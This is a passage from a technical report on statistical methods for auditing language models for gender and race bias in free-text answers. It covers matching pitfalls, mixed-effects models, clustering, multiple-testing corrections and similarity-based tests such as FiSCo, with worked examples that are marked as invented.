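| False gap | Short | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| False gap | All | 50% | 50% |

In the first case the model writes shorter answers to women, and short answers mention stock options less often. Matching on length hides this real gap.

In the second case, the name has no effect on whether the model mentions stock options. The model guesses at random that half the men and half the women are senior, and it mentions stock options to 80% of those users and 20% of the rest. It writes long answers to everyone it takes for senior. Among the other users, it writes long answers to 30 of the 50 men but only 10 of the 50 women. Supposed seniors therefore receive 50 of the 60 long answers to women, but only 50 of the 80 to men. Because of this difference,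 matching on length produces a gap in stock-option mentions of 12.5 percentage points in favour of women among the long answers.

The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes both routes to a wrong conclusion and calls adjusting for consequences of a treatment "almost always a bad idea". The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the exception. In this setting, comparing answers of equal length generally measures an effect of the name only if each answer would be the same length whether the signature was a woman's name or a man's.

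The mistake is common even among professional researchers. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) found it in 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals. They show that the resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction, and that a larger sample doesn't remove it.

Dropping refusals is a less obvious form of the same mistake. Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, reanalysed an experiment in which election officials got emails asking how to vote. They answered 70.5% of emails signed with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those signed with Latino names. Replies to Latino names were 3.5 percentage points less likely to be friendly, a difference that chance could explain. But officials who reply to everyone may be friendlier than those who reply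 only to some, so the two sets of replies aren't comparable. When Coppock counted missing replies as "not friendly", the gap was 6 points and statistically significant.

An auditor can treat a chatbot's refusals in the same way, so that a refusal fails the criterion "gives friendly advice." Coppock also describes limiting the comparison to officials who would have replied to either name, but nobody can observe who they are. Coppock instead calculated the range of effects consistent with the data, which ran from −66 to +65 points, too wide to be useful. A chatbot auditor has an advantage here, because repeated sampling can identify scenarios in which the model almost never refuses anyone.

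Comparing answers of equal length can still be useful. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) predicts which of two models' answers a judge would prefer if both were equally long, since judges tend to favour long answers. A similar estimate for two groups of users can help explain a gap, but the unadjusted gap measures the effect of the name.

### Real users need matching again

Matching becomes necessary again when users write their own prompts, because the auditor then faces the same problem as the exam board. A woman and a man who both want advice on pay may describe different jobs, and then nothing, including the request, is equal by design.

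In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) took real conversations from two datasets, including the PRISM collection that Kearney and colleagues used, and added the same questions about salaries, benefits, health, law and politics to each conversation. In the comparisons with a significant difference in recommended salary, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883, but individual conversations differed by up to $20,000. The best predictor of the advice was the topic of the earlier conversation, such as travel or a job search. Since groups differ somewhat in what they talk about, a gap between them could come from a difference in topics.

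Comparing users who discussed the same topic would remove that part of the gap. An auditor should do this to test whether the model reacts to signs of gender, but not to find out whether women end up with worse advice, because a gap caused by topic still affects the advice women get. In either case, the auditor should match only on what the user wrote before the model's first answer, since later messages may be reactions to it.

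Abeliuk and colleagues point out that fixing the wording isolates the cue but removes the variation found in real conversations, while matching on topic is more realistic but doesn't control for other differences between users.

The original DIF method fits quite well when the text being tested comes from people of differing ability. *Subgroup-Blind DIF Harness for LLM Judges* (Assuncao, 2026) proposes using it to audit language models that grade students' written work. The scheme hides each student's group from the grader, then compares the marks of students from different groups whom people have judged equally able. This avoids matching students by the grader's own marks, which would be biased if the grader were.

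### A uniform gap disappears

Matching on the total number of criteria met also brings in DIF's blindness to a bias that affects every question equally. A little algebra shows where it comes from. In the simplest model of a test, the log-odds of passing question j are

θ + dⱼ + δⱼ,

where θ is ability, dⱼ is how easy the question is, and δⱼ is its DIF against or in favour of the focal group. Now add some amount c to the ability of everyone in that group and subtract c from each δⱼ:

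(θ + c) + dⱼ + (δⱼ − c) = θ + dⱼ + δⱼ.

The predicted answers are the same whether a group has lower ability or every question is harder for that group by the same amount, so the data can't distinguish the two. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) proves for a more general model that separating them is impossible without further assumptions.

In an invented audit, a name halves the odds of meeting each of three criteria.

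| Criterion | Men's names | Women's names | Odds, men | Odds, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a figure to ask for | 80% | 67% | 4 | 2 |
| Suggests what to say | 50% | 33% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mentions stock options | 20% | 11% | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Answers to men meet 1.5 criteria on average, and answers to women meet 1.1. Suppose the criteria are independent within each group, and the auditor compares answers with equal totals. Among answers that meet exactly one criterion, the share that give a figure is 4 / (4 + 1 + 0.25) = 76% for men and 2 / (2 + 0.5 + 0.125) = 76% for women. Among answers that meet exactly two, it is 95% for both groups. The shares for the other two criteria also match between groups, so a Mantel-Haenszel test for DIF would give an odds ratio of 1 for all three criteria and would not detect that answers to women meet each one less often.

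Gaps on only some criteria cause a different problem. Wallin and Huang give an example with five questions whose true DIF is 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If an analyst wrongly assumes that the fifth question is fair and uses it as the anchor, the values become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. The three fair questions now appear biased in the opposite direction. Assuming that the typical question is fair gives the right answer here, because three of the five are. That assumption could fail for a rubric, because a name could easily affect most of the criteria.

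An auditor who controls the requests doesn't need these assumptions, because the raw gap on each criterion is already an effect of the cue. A gap shared by all the criteria also counts as a finding.

### A separate effect for each scenario

It is still useful to know whether a cue has the same effect everywhere or matters mainly in a few scenarios. A *mixed-effects model* can estimate both the average effect and how much it varies. Suppose an auditor has marked one criterion, such as whether an answer mentions flexible hours, in many scenarios with many names. Let P be the probability that an answer to scenario i with name n meets the criterion, and let Gₙ be 1 for women's names and 0 for men's. Then

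ln(P / (1 − P)) = μ + bᵢ + (β + ζᵢ)Gₙ + uₙ.

μ is the log-odds for a typical man's name in a typical scenario. bᵢ allows the criterion to be more common in some scenarios than in others. β is the average effect of a woman's name, and ζᵢ is how far the effect in scenario i departs from that average. uₙ allows for individual names, because a model may respond differently to Emily and Lakisha for reasons unrelated to gender. The terms bᵢ, ζᵢ and uₙ are *random effects*. The method treats each set as draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates how wide the curve is.

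ζᵢ is the nearest thing in an audit to DIF. It shows that a scenario is unusual compared with the others, just as DIF shows that a question is unusual compared with the rest of the test. The big difference lies in β. In an exam, testers would put a gap shared by all questions down to ability and set it aside. In an audit it is an effect of the cue, and often the main result. An auditor who copied the exam boards and reported only the scenarios with a large ζᵢ would miss a model that gave every woman slightly worse advice. With several criteria, the same equation can have a separate effect for each criterion.

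The core of this model comes from research on treatments. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) used it in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* to ask whether antidepressants relieve all symptoms equally. Their data covered 5,313 patients from 24 trials, rated on 17 symptoms. Their β is the drug's average effect, and they describe ζᵢ as uniform DIF caused by the treatment. In an audit, names replace patients and scenarios replace symptoms. Vohra and Ravikiran used random effects for names and applications in their audit of decisions. The combined model for scored free text is this report's own derivation, and an auditor should first try it on data with a *planted disparity*, a group difference of known size.

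The drugs helped on average (β = −0.20 in log-odds), but the effect varied widely between symptoms, with a standard deviation of 0.18. When Gilbert and colleagues allowed for this variation, the standard error of β rose from 0.027 to 0.052, about as much as if they had lost three quarters of the patients. It rose because a different list of symptoms could have given a different average. The smaller standard error is right for a claim about only the 17 symptoms on the list. An auditor who makes a claim about career advice in general has to allow for the choice of scenarios in the same way.

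The model also gives a range for the effect in a new scenario:

β ± 1.96 √(σζ² + SE²),

where σζ is the standard deviation of the scenario effects and SE is the standard error of β. For an invented audit with β = −0.40, SE = 0.12 and σζ = 0.30, the average effect lies between about −0.64 and −0.16, so women's names clearly lower the odds on average. But the range for a new scenario is −1.03 to +0.23, which means that in some scenarios the effect could be reversed. For the antidepressants, the corresponding range was −0.58 to +0.17, from a large benefit to moderate harm.

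An auditor needs many names to fit this model, because each name belongs to only one group and differences between names can be mistaken for differences between groups. When Vohra and Ravikiran collected four times as much data for one comparison, the model attributed variation to names and the interval became five times wider.

### 400 answers from 40 names

Leaving out the name effects is tempting, because it makes the sample look much larger. Suppose an auditor asks one question under 20 women's names and 20 men's names, and collects ten answers for each. That is 400 answers, but answers to the same name may resemble one another. If their correlation is ρ and there are m answers per name, the sample is less informative than it looks by a factor called the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026) takes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

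1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten answers per name and a correlation of 0.6 between answers for the same name, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so the 400 answers carry about as much information as 400 / 6.4 ≈ 63 independent ones.

Suppose 44% of the answers to women and 56% of the answers to men mention stock options. The p-value is about 0.016 if the auditor treats all 400 answers as independent, and about 0.34 with the design effect. If gender had no effect, an auditor who ignored the correlation would get a significant result about 44% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

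Collecting more answers per name would barely help. With 100 answers per name, the total is 4,000, but the effective sample rises only from 63 to 66. Using 400 names once each would give an effective sample of 400. A correlation of 0.6 is high, and the auditor should estimate it from the data. At 0.05, the original 400 answers would give an effective sample of about 276.

Models can also give the same answer each time a prompt is repeated. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, ran each medical scenario ten times per model and treated each run as a separate participant, but noted that individual models often gave the same response in most runs. They based their confidence intervals on differences between models, which avoids counting the repeats as independent evidence. An auditor who sends each prompt several times should add another random effect to the equation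 above for each combination of name and scenario.

A simpler remedy is to average the answers for each name and compare the 20 averages for women with the 20 for men. *Clustered standard errors* serve much the same purpose without the averaging step. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes them as a sliding scale, from counting a whole cluster as one observation when its answers are identical to counting each answer separately when they are unrelated.

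In an audit that crosses names with scenarios, answers that share a name or a scenario can be alike, so there are two kinds of cluster. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) combined 116 survey questions with up to 2,700 invented biographies. When the analysis allowed for both kinds of cluster, the large effect of a person's stated ideology remained, but several small effects of race and age were no longer significant.

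Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum, so even 40 names is slightly too few. With 11 to 20 clusters, it puts the actual false positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8–12%. In simulations with clustered questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian model with the clusters built in gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

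### Correcting for many scenarios and criteria

An auditor with 30 scenarios and five criteria could run 150 separate tests. The mixed-effects model reduces the risk of false positives by using only two tests per criterion, one for the average effect β and one for whether the effect varies between scenarios. It also pulls extreme estimates of ζᵢ toward zero when they are based on little data, so a scenario is less likely to stand out by chance.

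If the auditor then wants to name particular scenarios, those tests need a correction. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false positive, which is suitable when a single accusation would be serious. It also misses many real differences. The *Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results it flags. The auditor ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

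p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × q,

where q is the acceptable share, often 5%. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as discoveries.

For example, suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.022, 0.028, 0.30 and 0.60, and their thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is below its threshold, so the first three results all count, even though the second is slightly above its own. Under Bonferroni, only the first would count. The standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way, and tests of criteria marked on the same answers may not meet that requirement.

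The correction has to cover every test the auditor ran, not just the ones in the final table. Abeliuk and colleagues gave three models requests in nine domains under Chilean names that suggested different social classes, and scored the answers on about ten measures. That makes roughly 270 tests for one comparison of groups, of which 13 or 14 would be significant by chance at the 5% level. They corrected their comparisons of individual words but not jointly across domains, models and measures, so they call the pattern they found in employment advice descriptive. Some of the differences in that pattern had p-values below 0.001, which chance would rarely produce even in 270 tests, but those at the 0.05 level are much weaker evidence.

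## Comparing whole answers by their similarity

An auditor can avoid choosing criteria by comparing whole answers, usually with a *similarity score*, a number that measures how close two answers are in meaning or wording. If the name has no effect, an answer to a woman should be about as similar to an answer to a man as it is to an answer to another woman. The auditor needs the comparison within a group because sampling variation makes even two answers to Emily differ.

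In this invented example, a model answers the salary question for three women's names and three men's names.

| Pairs compared | Similarity scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers to women | 0.62, 0.58, 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two answers to men | 0.64, 0.60, 0.56 | 0.60 |
| One answer to each | 0.52, 0.48, 0.50, 0.54, 0.46, 0.50, 0.49, 0.51, 0.50 | 0.50 |

Answers to different groups are less alike than answers to the same group, which suggests that the name affects the answers. The strength of this evidence is much harder to judge, because all 15 scores come from only six answers.

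### FiSCo compares answers claim by claim

Xu and colleagues call their method FiSCo, short for Fine-grained Semantic Comparison. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, splits each answer into separate claims. For each pair of answers, it then checks every claim in one against the other, in both directions. It labels a claim *entailment* if the other answer fully supports it, *contradiction* if the other answer conflicts with it, and *neutral* otherwise. The similarity score is

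S = (αC_E + βC_N + γC_C) / (C_E + C_N + C_C),

where C_E, C_N and C_C are the numbers of claims with each label, counted over both answers, and α, β and γ are weights. By default α is 1 and the other two are 0, so S is simply the share of claims that the other answer supports. Suppose one answer makes four claims, three of which the other supports, and the other makes six claims, three of which the first supports. Then S = (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6.

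Splitting answers into claims, as FiSCo does, helps distinguish texts that share most of their wording but differ in meaning. Xu and colleagues compare a sentence about a woman who plans a master's degree in computer science with one about a man who plans a master's in engineering management. BERTScore, which matches words by their meaning in context, gives the two a similarity of 0.95, while FiSCo gives them 0.27. But FiSCo's default weights treat a contradiction like an omission, so advice not to negotiate counts as no further from "ask for 12% more" than advice that never mentions a figure.

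Names and pronouns can also make pairs of answers within a group look more alike than pairs from different groups, even if the advice is identical. The auditor should replace them with neutral words before measuring similarity, as when hiding the cue from a judge model.

With k answers per group, there are k² pairs between the groups and k(k − 1) pairs within them, counting both groups. Ten answers per group give 100 and 90. FiSCo compares the two averages with Welch's t-test, which does not assume that both sets of scores have the same spread:

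t = (S̄_between − S̄_within) / √(σ²_between/N_between + σ²_within/N_within).

Here S̄ is an average score, σ² a variance and N a number of pairs. A large negative t means that answers from different groups are less alike than answers from the same group. FiSCo flags a question when the p-value is below 0.05.

### How often FiSCo is right

To check the similarity score, Xu and colleagues had people read three answers to the same question and decide which of two was closer in meaning to the third, or whether both were equally close. FiSCo matched the human verdict 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the next best method, SimCSE, and 61% for a simple comparison of word counts. Agreement between the annotators themselves was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.395 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers discarded cases that stayed in dispute after three rounds, so the 80% applies only to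 cases that people could settle.

The score also depends on the model that checks the claims. On 400 pairs of answers, Llama's scores had rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.57 with those of three other models. This is moderate agreement at best, although Xu and colleagues call it high consistency. An auditor who switched checkers could easily flag different questions.

A second check tested whether FiSCo can tell groups apart. For each question, GPT-4o produced three sets of ten answers, two for the same persona and one for a different persona. A good method should find a difference only when the personas differ. FiSCo was right 70% of the time. The next best method, which compares overlapping word sequences, was right 67% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

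The average hides a high rate of false alarms. FiSCo recognised 75–76% of the sets that came from different personas, but it judged sets from the same persona to be alike only 63–67% of the time. It therefore raised a false alarm in about a third of same-persona comparisons, when its threshold should allow 5%. The differences it detected were also easy ones. In the question about career planning, the woman was a recent graduate and the man was middle-aged with over ten years of experience, so any sensible adviser would give them different advice.

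Xu and colleagues then ran FiSCo on nine models that are now old. They used names to signal gender and race, and stated ages directly. The share of questions FiSCo flagged ranged from 5% (Claude 3 Sonnet, for gender) to 37% (Mistral 7B, for race).

| Model | Age | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13% | 5% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19% | 32% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 26% | 13% | 33% |
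| Mistral 7B | 21% | 28% | 37% |

If the test worked as intended, chance alone would produce a rate of 5%, so Claude 3 Sonnet's result for gender is no evidence of bias, but most of the others would be. If FiSCo produced false positives as often here as it did with the GPT-4o personas, however, chance could explain nearly every figure in the table. The false-positive rates may differ because these models ran at temperature zero, so the variation within a group came from differences between prompts, such as the name, rather than from repeated sampling. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates, but they don't clearly support the recommendation to use larger models, because Llama 3 70B had higher rates than Llama 3 8B for age and race.

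The researchers also removed answers that were incomplete, off-topic or shorter than 30 words. If a model refuses one group more often, this step discards some of the evidence, just as dropping unanswered emails did in Coppock's experiment.

### Pairs that share an answer

Welch's test assumes that the similarity scores are independent. But with ten answers per group, each answer contributes to 19 scores, so one unusual answer changes all 19. In the example with three answers per group, the test gives a p-value below 0.0001, which is implausibly low for only six answers.

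A *permutation test* avoids the problem by shuffling whole answers, as in the earlier comparison of seven mentions of flexible hours with three. The auditor keeps the six answers and all their similarity scores, reassigns the labels "woman" and "man", and recalculates the gap between the two averages. There are only 20 ways to label three of six answers "woman". Swapping the two labels doesn't change which answers are grouped together, so each division into two groups appears twice among the 20. The real division gives the largest gap here, but the p-value is still 2/20 = 0.10, the lowest this test can give with three answers per group. An auditor using it therefore can't get a significant result from so few answers, however much the groups differ.

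| Answers per group | Pairs between groups | Pairs within groups | Possible labellings | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 6 | 36 | 30 | 924 | 0.0022 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

Four answers per group are enough to reach a p-value of 0.05. But six per group are not quite enough to reach 0.002, the threshold an auditor running 25 tests would need after a Bonferroni correction.

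Welch's test can give p-values that are far too small, even with larger samples. Suppose a pair of answers scores 1 if both or neither mention flexible hours, and 0 otherwise. Eight of ten answers to women mention them, and two of ten answers to men do. Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.000005. Reshuffling the group labels gives 0.023, more than 4,000 times as large.

At the 5% threshold, though, the problem is smaller than this suggests. If half of all answers mention flexible hours regardless of the name, Welch's test on ten answers per group raises a false alarm about 4% of the time. An unusual answer lowers 9 of the 90 scores within groups and 10 of the 100 between them, which is a tenth of each, so its effects on the two averages largely cancel. The test fails at stricter thresholds. At 0.2%, it raises a false alarm about 1.3% of the time, more than six times too often, so a correction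 for multiple tests would not limit false alarms as intended.

The shared answers therefore probably don't explain why FiSCo flagged a third of the sets from the same persona. Another possible cause is that the answers in each set were not drawn independently. If GPT-4o wrote all ten in a single reply, for example, they would resemble one another more than answers from another reply, and any test that treats them as independent would produce false positives.

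Reshuffling answers one by one also goes wrong when several answers share a name, because it doesn't account for how similar those answers are. The auditor should reshuffle whole names instead. With three women's names and three men's names, there are then only 20 ways to assign the gender labels, so the p-value can't go below 0.10, even with a thousand answers per name.

Using several scenarios can make up for having few answers in each, as long as every answer has a different name. The auditor reshuffles the labels separately within each scenario and averages the gap over all scenarios. With three answers per group, two scenarios allow 400 labellings. This tests whether names matter across the set of scenarios, but it can't identify which scenario produced the gap. If the same names appear in every scenario, the auditor has to relabel each name the same way throughout, so adding scenarios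 no longer adds labellings.

### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Rauba and colleagues use a permutation test in what they call *distribution-based perturbation analysis*. It applies to any change in a prompt, including a different name. The auditor collects k answers to the original prompt and k to the changed one. An embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, or *embedding*, that represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers with embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

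s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Embeddings that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1.

The method then compares two collections of scores. P₀ contains the scores for pairs of answers to the original prompt, and P₁ contains the scores for pairs with one answer to each prompt. Instead of comparing averages, it measures the difference between the collections with the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*:

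JSD = ½ D(P₀‖M) + ½ D(P₁‖M), with M = ½(P₀ + P₁).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For scores split into bins i, D(P‖M) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Mᵢ). The result is zero when the two collections have the same distribution and, with natural logarithms, at most 0.69. For example, if 80% of the scores in P₀ are high and only 50% in P₁, the result is about 0.05. Unlike a comparison of averages, it can also detect a change in the spread or shape of the scores.

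To get a p-value, the auditor reshuffles the raw answers between the two prompts B times and recalculates the divergence each time. If c of the reshuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B). *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) described an earlier version of the method that reshuffled the similarity scores instead. That was a mistake, because scores that share an answer are correlated, and the 2025 version corrects it. With ten answers per prompt, one unusual answer to the original prompt lowers 9 of the 45 scores in P₀ but only 10 of the 100 in P₁. These effects don't cancel as they do in FiSCo, so one odd answer can look like an effect of the prompt.

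The method still doesn't fully suit an audit, because it measures similarity within a group only among answers to the original prompt, and neither the women's prompt nor the men's is the original. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 among answers to women and 0.80 among answers to men. The average between the groups could be as high as √(0.60 × 0.80) ≈ 0.69, which would make answers from different groups look unusually alike compared with the women's average but unusually different compared with the men's. Pooling both groups, as FiSCo does, gives an average of 0.70 within groups. This is almost the same as the average between them, so it nearly hides how much more the answers to women vary. An auditor should report the averages for women, for men and between the groups.

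### Doctors, comedians and the choice of embedding

Rauba and colleagues tested their method by adding an instruction to play a role, such as "Act as a doctor", to a healthcare question. They expected medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and roles such as a comedian or a child to change them. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 mostly followed this pattern. None of the four medical roles produced a significant change in either model, but five of the eight results for the other roles were significant.

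They concluded that smaller models were less consistent. Gemma-2-9B's answers, for example, changed significantly for three of the medical roles and none of the others. But Llama-3.1-8B, also a smaller model, followed the expected pattern better than GPT-4, with no significant changes for medical roles and significant changes for three of the others.

The divergence is also hard to read as an effect size because it is usually above zero even when the prompt has no effect, since two limited samples of scores rarely match exactly. For GPT-4, the divergence was 0.22 for the doctor, which was not significant, and 0.32 for the comedian, which was significant. An auditor should compare it with the values from the reshuffled answers, not with zero.

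The result for medical roles depended on the embedding model. The main experiment used OpenAI's ada-002. When Rauba and colleagues repeated it with three other embedding models, all four medical roles produced significant changes with every one. All four were also significant when they replaced the Jensen-Shannon divergence with another measure, the energy distance.

| Role | ada-002 | Jasper | Stella | Kalm |
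|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.21 | 0.07* | 0.07* | 0.03* |
| Medical supervisor | 0.17 | 0.09* | 0.08* | 0.05* |
| Comedian | 0.24 | 0.36* | 0.31* | 0.23* |
| Child | 0.33* | 0.48* | 0.41* | 0.35* |

(An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.)

Rauba and colleagues stress that the ranking of the roles stays fairly consistent, and that the child and the comedian produce the largest changes under the three other models. The reversal is more worrying for an audit, because an instruction to act as a doctor probably does change the answers a little, and the analysis with ada-002 did not detect it. If the prompt had instead changed from a man's name to a woman's, an auditor using ada-002 might have reported no evidence of a difference. The auditor should choose the embedding model and the distance measure before seeing the answers, and repeat the analysis with at least one alternative.

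Long prompts can also hide a difference. When Rauba and colleagues lengthened the prompt to 800 or 900 tokens, none of the eight roles had a significant effect. A name at the top of a long conversation may likewise have less influence than the same name in a one-line request, so results from short prompts may not apply to long conversations.

In another experiment, they gave models a patient's details and asked for advice on heart disease. Some changes to the details, such as a new name, should not have affected the advice, while others, such as a different cholesterol level, should have. The false positive rate is the share of the first kind of change that the test detected, and the true positive rate is the share of the second. An auditor can use the same check, because a test that can't detect a change in cholesterol is not good evidence that the patient's name makes no difference. But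 a "false positive" could be a real response to the name, so the check measures the model and the test together.

Rauba and colleagues put the cost of embedding the text for 50,000 changed prompts at between $2 and $13. FiSCo costs more because a language model has to check the claims in every pair of answers, and 20 answers make 190 pairs.

### Variability within each group

Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, treat variability as a finding in its own right. They define *subgroup sensitivity* as the unpredictability of a model's answers to prompts in one group's style, and *cross-group consistency* as the divergence between the answers to two groups (so a high value means the answers are less consistent). In symbols, sensitivity is the conditional entropy

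H(Ŷ | X, t, g),

where Ŷ is the answer, X the wording of the prompt, t the task and g the group. It is zero when the model always gives the same kind of answer to a given wording, and it rises as the answers spread over more kinds.

To apply this to free text, they had Llama 2 13B rewrite each prompt five times in the style of each of four groups, then had OpenThinker-7B answer the rewritten prompts. They embedded the answers and sorted them into four clusters of similar meaning. This gave each group a distribution over the clusters, and they compared these distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. On prompts from BOLD, a collection of sentence openings about people and professions, sensitivity was 0.69 for the style of Black women, 0.49 for white men, and 0.36 for both white women and Black men. The divergence between groups reached 0.28.

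Measuring how much answers vary is valuable because erratic advice can leave a user worse off in a way that average similarity misses. But the study's numbers are weak evidence. Zhong and colleagues report no significance test, and entropy and divergence, like the divergences between roles, can differ by chance. The rewritten prompts are also caricatures. One prompt in the style of a Black woman begins "Hey girl" and refers to "edumacation". If Llama 2's imitations of Black women varied more than its imitations of other groups, the answers would probably vary more too. The study shows how two models respond to another model's stereotypes, and real Black women may get different results.

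### A fixed threshold and a neutral baseline

CAFFE, the testing framework of Parziale and colleagues, sends each prompt of a counterfactual pair once and fails the pair if the similarity of the two answers is below a fixed threshold. They use 0.7 in their worked example and 0.9 in their evaluation. CAFFE omits the comparison within groups, so sampling variation alone can make a model fail.

The failure rate depends heavily on how CAFFE measures similarity. GPT-4o mini failed 75% of 10,858 pairs when CAFFE used latent semantic analysis, which compares texts by the words that tend to occur together. Its highest failure rate was 6.32% when CAFFE used the cosine similarity of BERT embeddings. A score of 0.9 evidently indicates different degrees of similarity under the two measures.

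Parziale and colleagues chose latent semantic analysis because it found the most "fairness bugs". That is a poor reason, since a measure that classified every pair as different would find even more. Their comparison with an earlier framework, METAL, has the same flaw. On requests to detect toxic text, Llama 2's failure rate was about 32% under METAL and 94% under CAFFE. The comparison doesn't show whether the higher figure reflects better detection or many more false alarms. As with the SCOPE prompts, many of the requests are about a group, so the right answers may differ. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that different answers may both be appropriate, and they leave the final judgment to a human tester.

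An auditor who wants a similarity threshold for passing can base it on how much the model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. If 95% of pairs of answers to an identical prompt have a similarity above 0.74, then 0.74 is a more defensible threshold than 0.9. About 5% of pairs will still fall below it by chance, so a single failure is weak evidence, and only a failure rate well above 5% suggests that the demographic group affects the answers.

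In *DiFair-LLM*, Cohen-Inger, Zaady and colleagues (2025) measure the semantic distance between groups' answers, apply statistical tests that don't assume normally distributed data, and rank the groups by how far their answers are from those to a neutral prompt with no group cue. Across eight models, they found minimal disparities for gender but significant ones for ethnicity and age, especially for older adults.

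A ranking like this can show which groups a model treats as unlike its default user, but it doesn't compare the groups with each other. If the model recommends asking for 10% when the prompt has no name, 8% for women and 12% for men, both groups may be equally far from the baseline, but they are further from each other. The earlier cautions about prompts with no cue also apply, since the model may assume a default user and any added detail may change its answer.

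### Different does not mean worse

Similarity scores don't show which group a model favors. If a model recommends 8% to women and 12% to men, swapping the two sets of answers leaves every score unchanged. An auditor also can't tell from the scores whether one group gets worse advice or the answers differ harmlessly, as when a story's main character shares the user's gender.

An important difference can have little effect on the similarity of long answers. Suppose each answer makes ten claims, nine of which never change. The tenth recommends a raise of 12% in 70% of answers to men and 30% of answers to women, and a raise of 8% in the rest. By FiSCo's formula, two answers that disagree on the raise have a similarity of 0.9. The average similarity is 0.958 within groups and 0.942 between them, so a gap of 40 percentage points in how often the model recommends the higher raise becomes a gap of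 0.016 in similarity. In real answers the other nine claims would vary too, which could easily make so small a gap hard to detect. An auditor who already suspects that the recommended raises differ would do better to compare them directly.

Another approach that needs no criteria gives some indication of what differs. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), an audit of models that answer library reference questions, trains classifiers to predict the user's group from the answer. If the answers are equivalent, the predictions should be about as accurate as chance. The audit tested three models with three classifiers each, so it divided the significance threshold by nine. It then identified the words that helped a classifier most and assessed whether they reflected bias or a legitimate difference.

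The classifier can find patterns in vocabulary that an average similarity would hide, but it misses differences in meaning between answers that use the same words. As with word counts, the auditor should delete the users' names first and measure accuracy on answers that the classifier has not seen.

Even a valid test of whole answers can't show that the group cue caused the difference. Acharyya (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, points out that an ordinary test of equality may detect a difference between answers to two prompts that mean the same thing, so the auditor also needs to compare answers to paraphrased prompts. To find out whether either group got worse advice, the auditor has to score the answers against criteria.

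## Separating the group cue from ordinary rewording

A permutation test may give strong evidence that a model's answers change when the name in the prompt changes from Emily to Greg. The model's sensitivity to small changes in wording could produce the same result, so the test doesn't show that gender caused the difference.

### One treatment, many versions

Medical statisticians met this problem long before language models. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give the example of surgery. If three surgeons perform the same operation with different results, "the effect of surgery" on a patient is not a single number. Let Y(a, k) be the patient's outcome under treatment a in version k, here the operation by surgeon k. There is one effect of a only if

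Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for all versions k and k′.

VanderWeele's name for this condition is *treatment variation irrelevance*.

In an audit, the treatment is a change of gender, and each way of wording that change is a version of the treatment, such as replacing "she" with "he", "Emily" with "Greg", or "I am a woman" with "I am a man". Yang and colleagues argue that each edit is a *compound treatment* because it changes both the attribute and the words that express it, and the model may be responding to either.

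Auditors can borrow two remedies from the medical literature. One is to narrow the claim to a single version of the cue, such as the effect of writing "Greg" instead of "Emily" in one particular request. That result is hard to dispute but not very interesting. The other is to try many versions and check whether the effect stays the same, which it often doesn't. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent models 14.8 million requests for advice with various cues for race and gender. Different cues for the same group changed the answers in ways that only partly overlapped, and the gaps between groups varied in both size and direction.

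The remaining option is to average over versions, much as a patient who can't choose the surgeon wants to know the average outcome across surgeons. Yang and colleagues do this and compare the result with how much the answers change after a harmless edit of the same size.

### A placebo for prompts

Their main baseline is a *paraphrase baseline*. For each prompt, they measured the share of tokens the demographic edit changed, then had GPT-5.2 reword the same share of the original, to within half a percentage point, in up to 50 attempts. In one patient's message, the gender swap changed 1 of 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense" in the description of an ache. Their simpler baseline adds a fixed, irrelevant sentence, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment."

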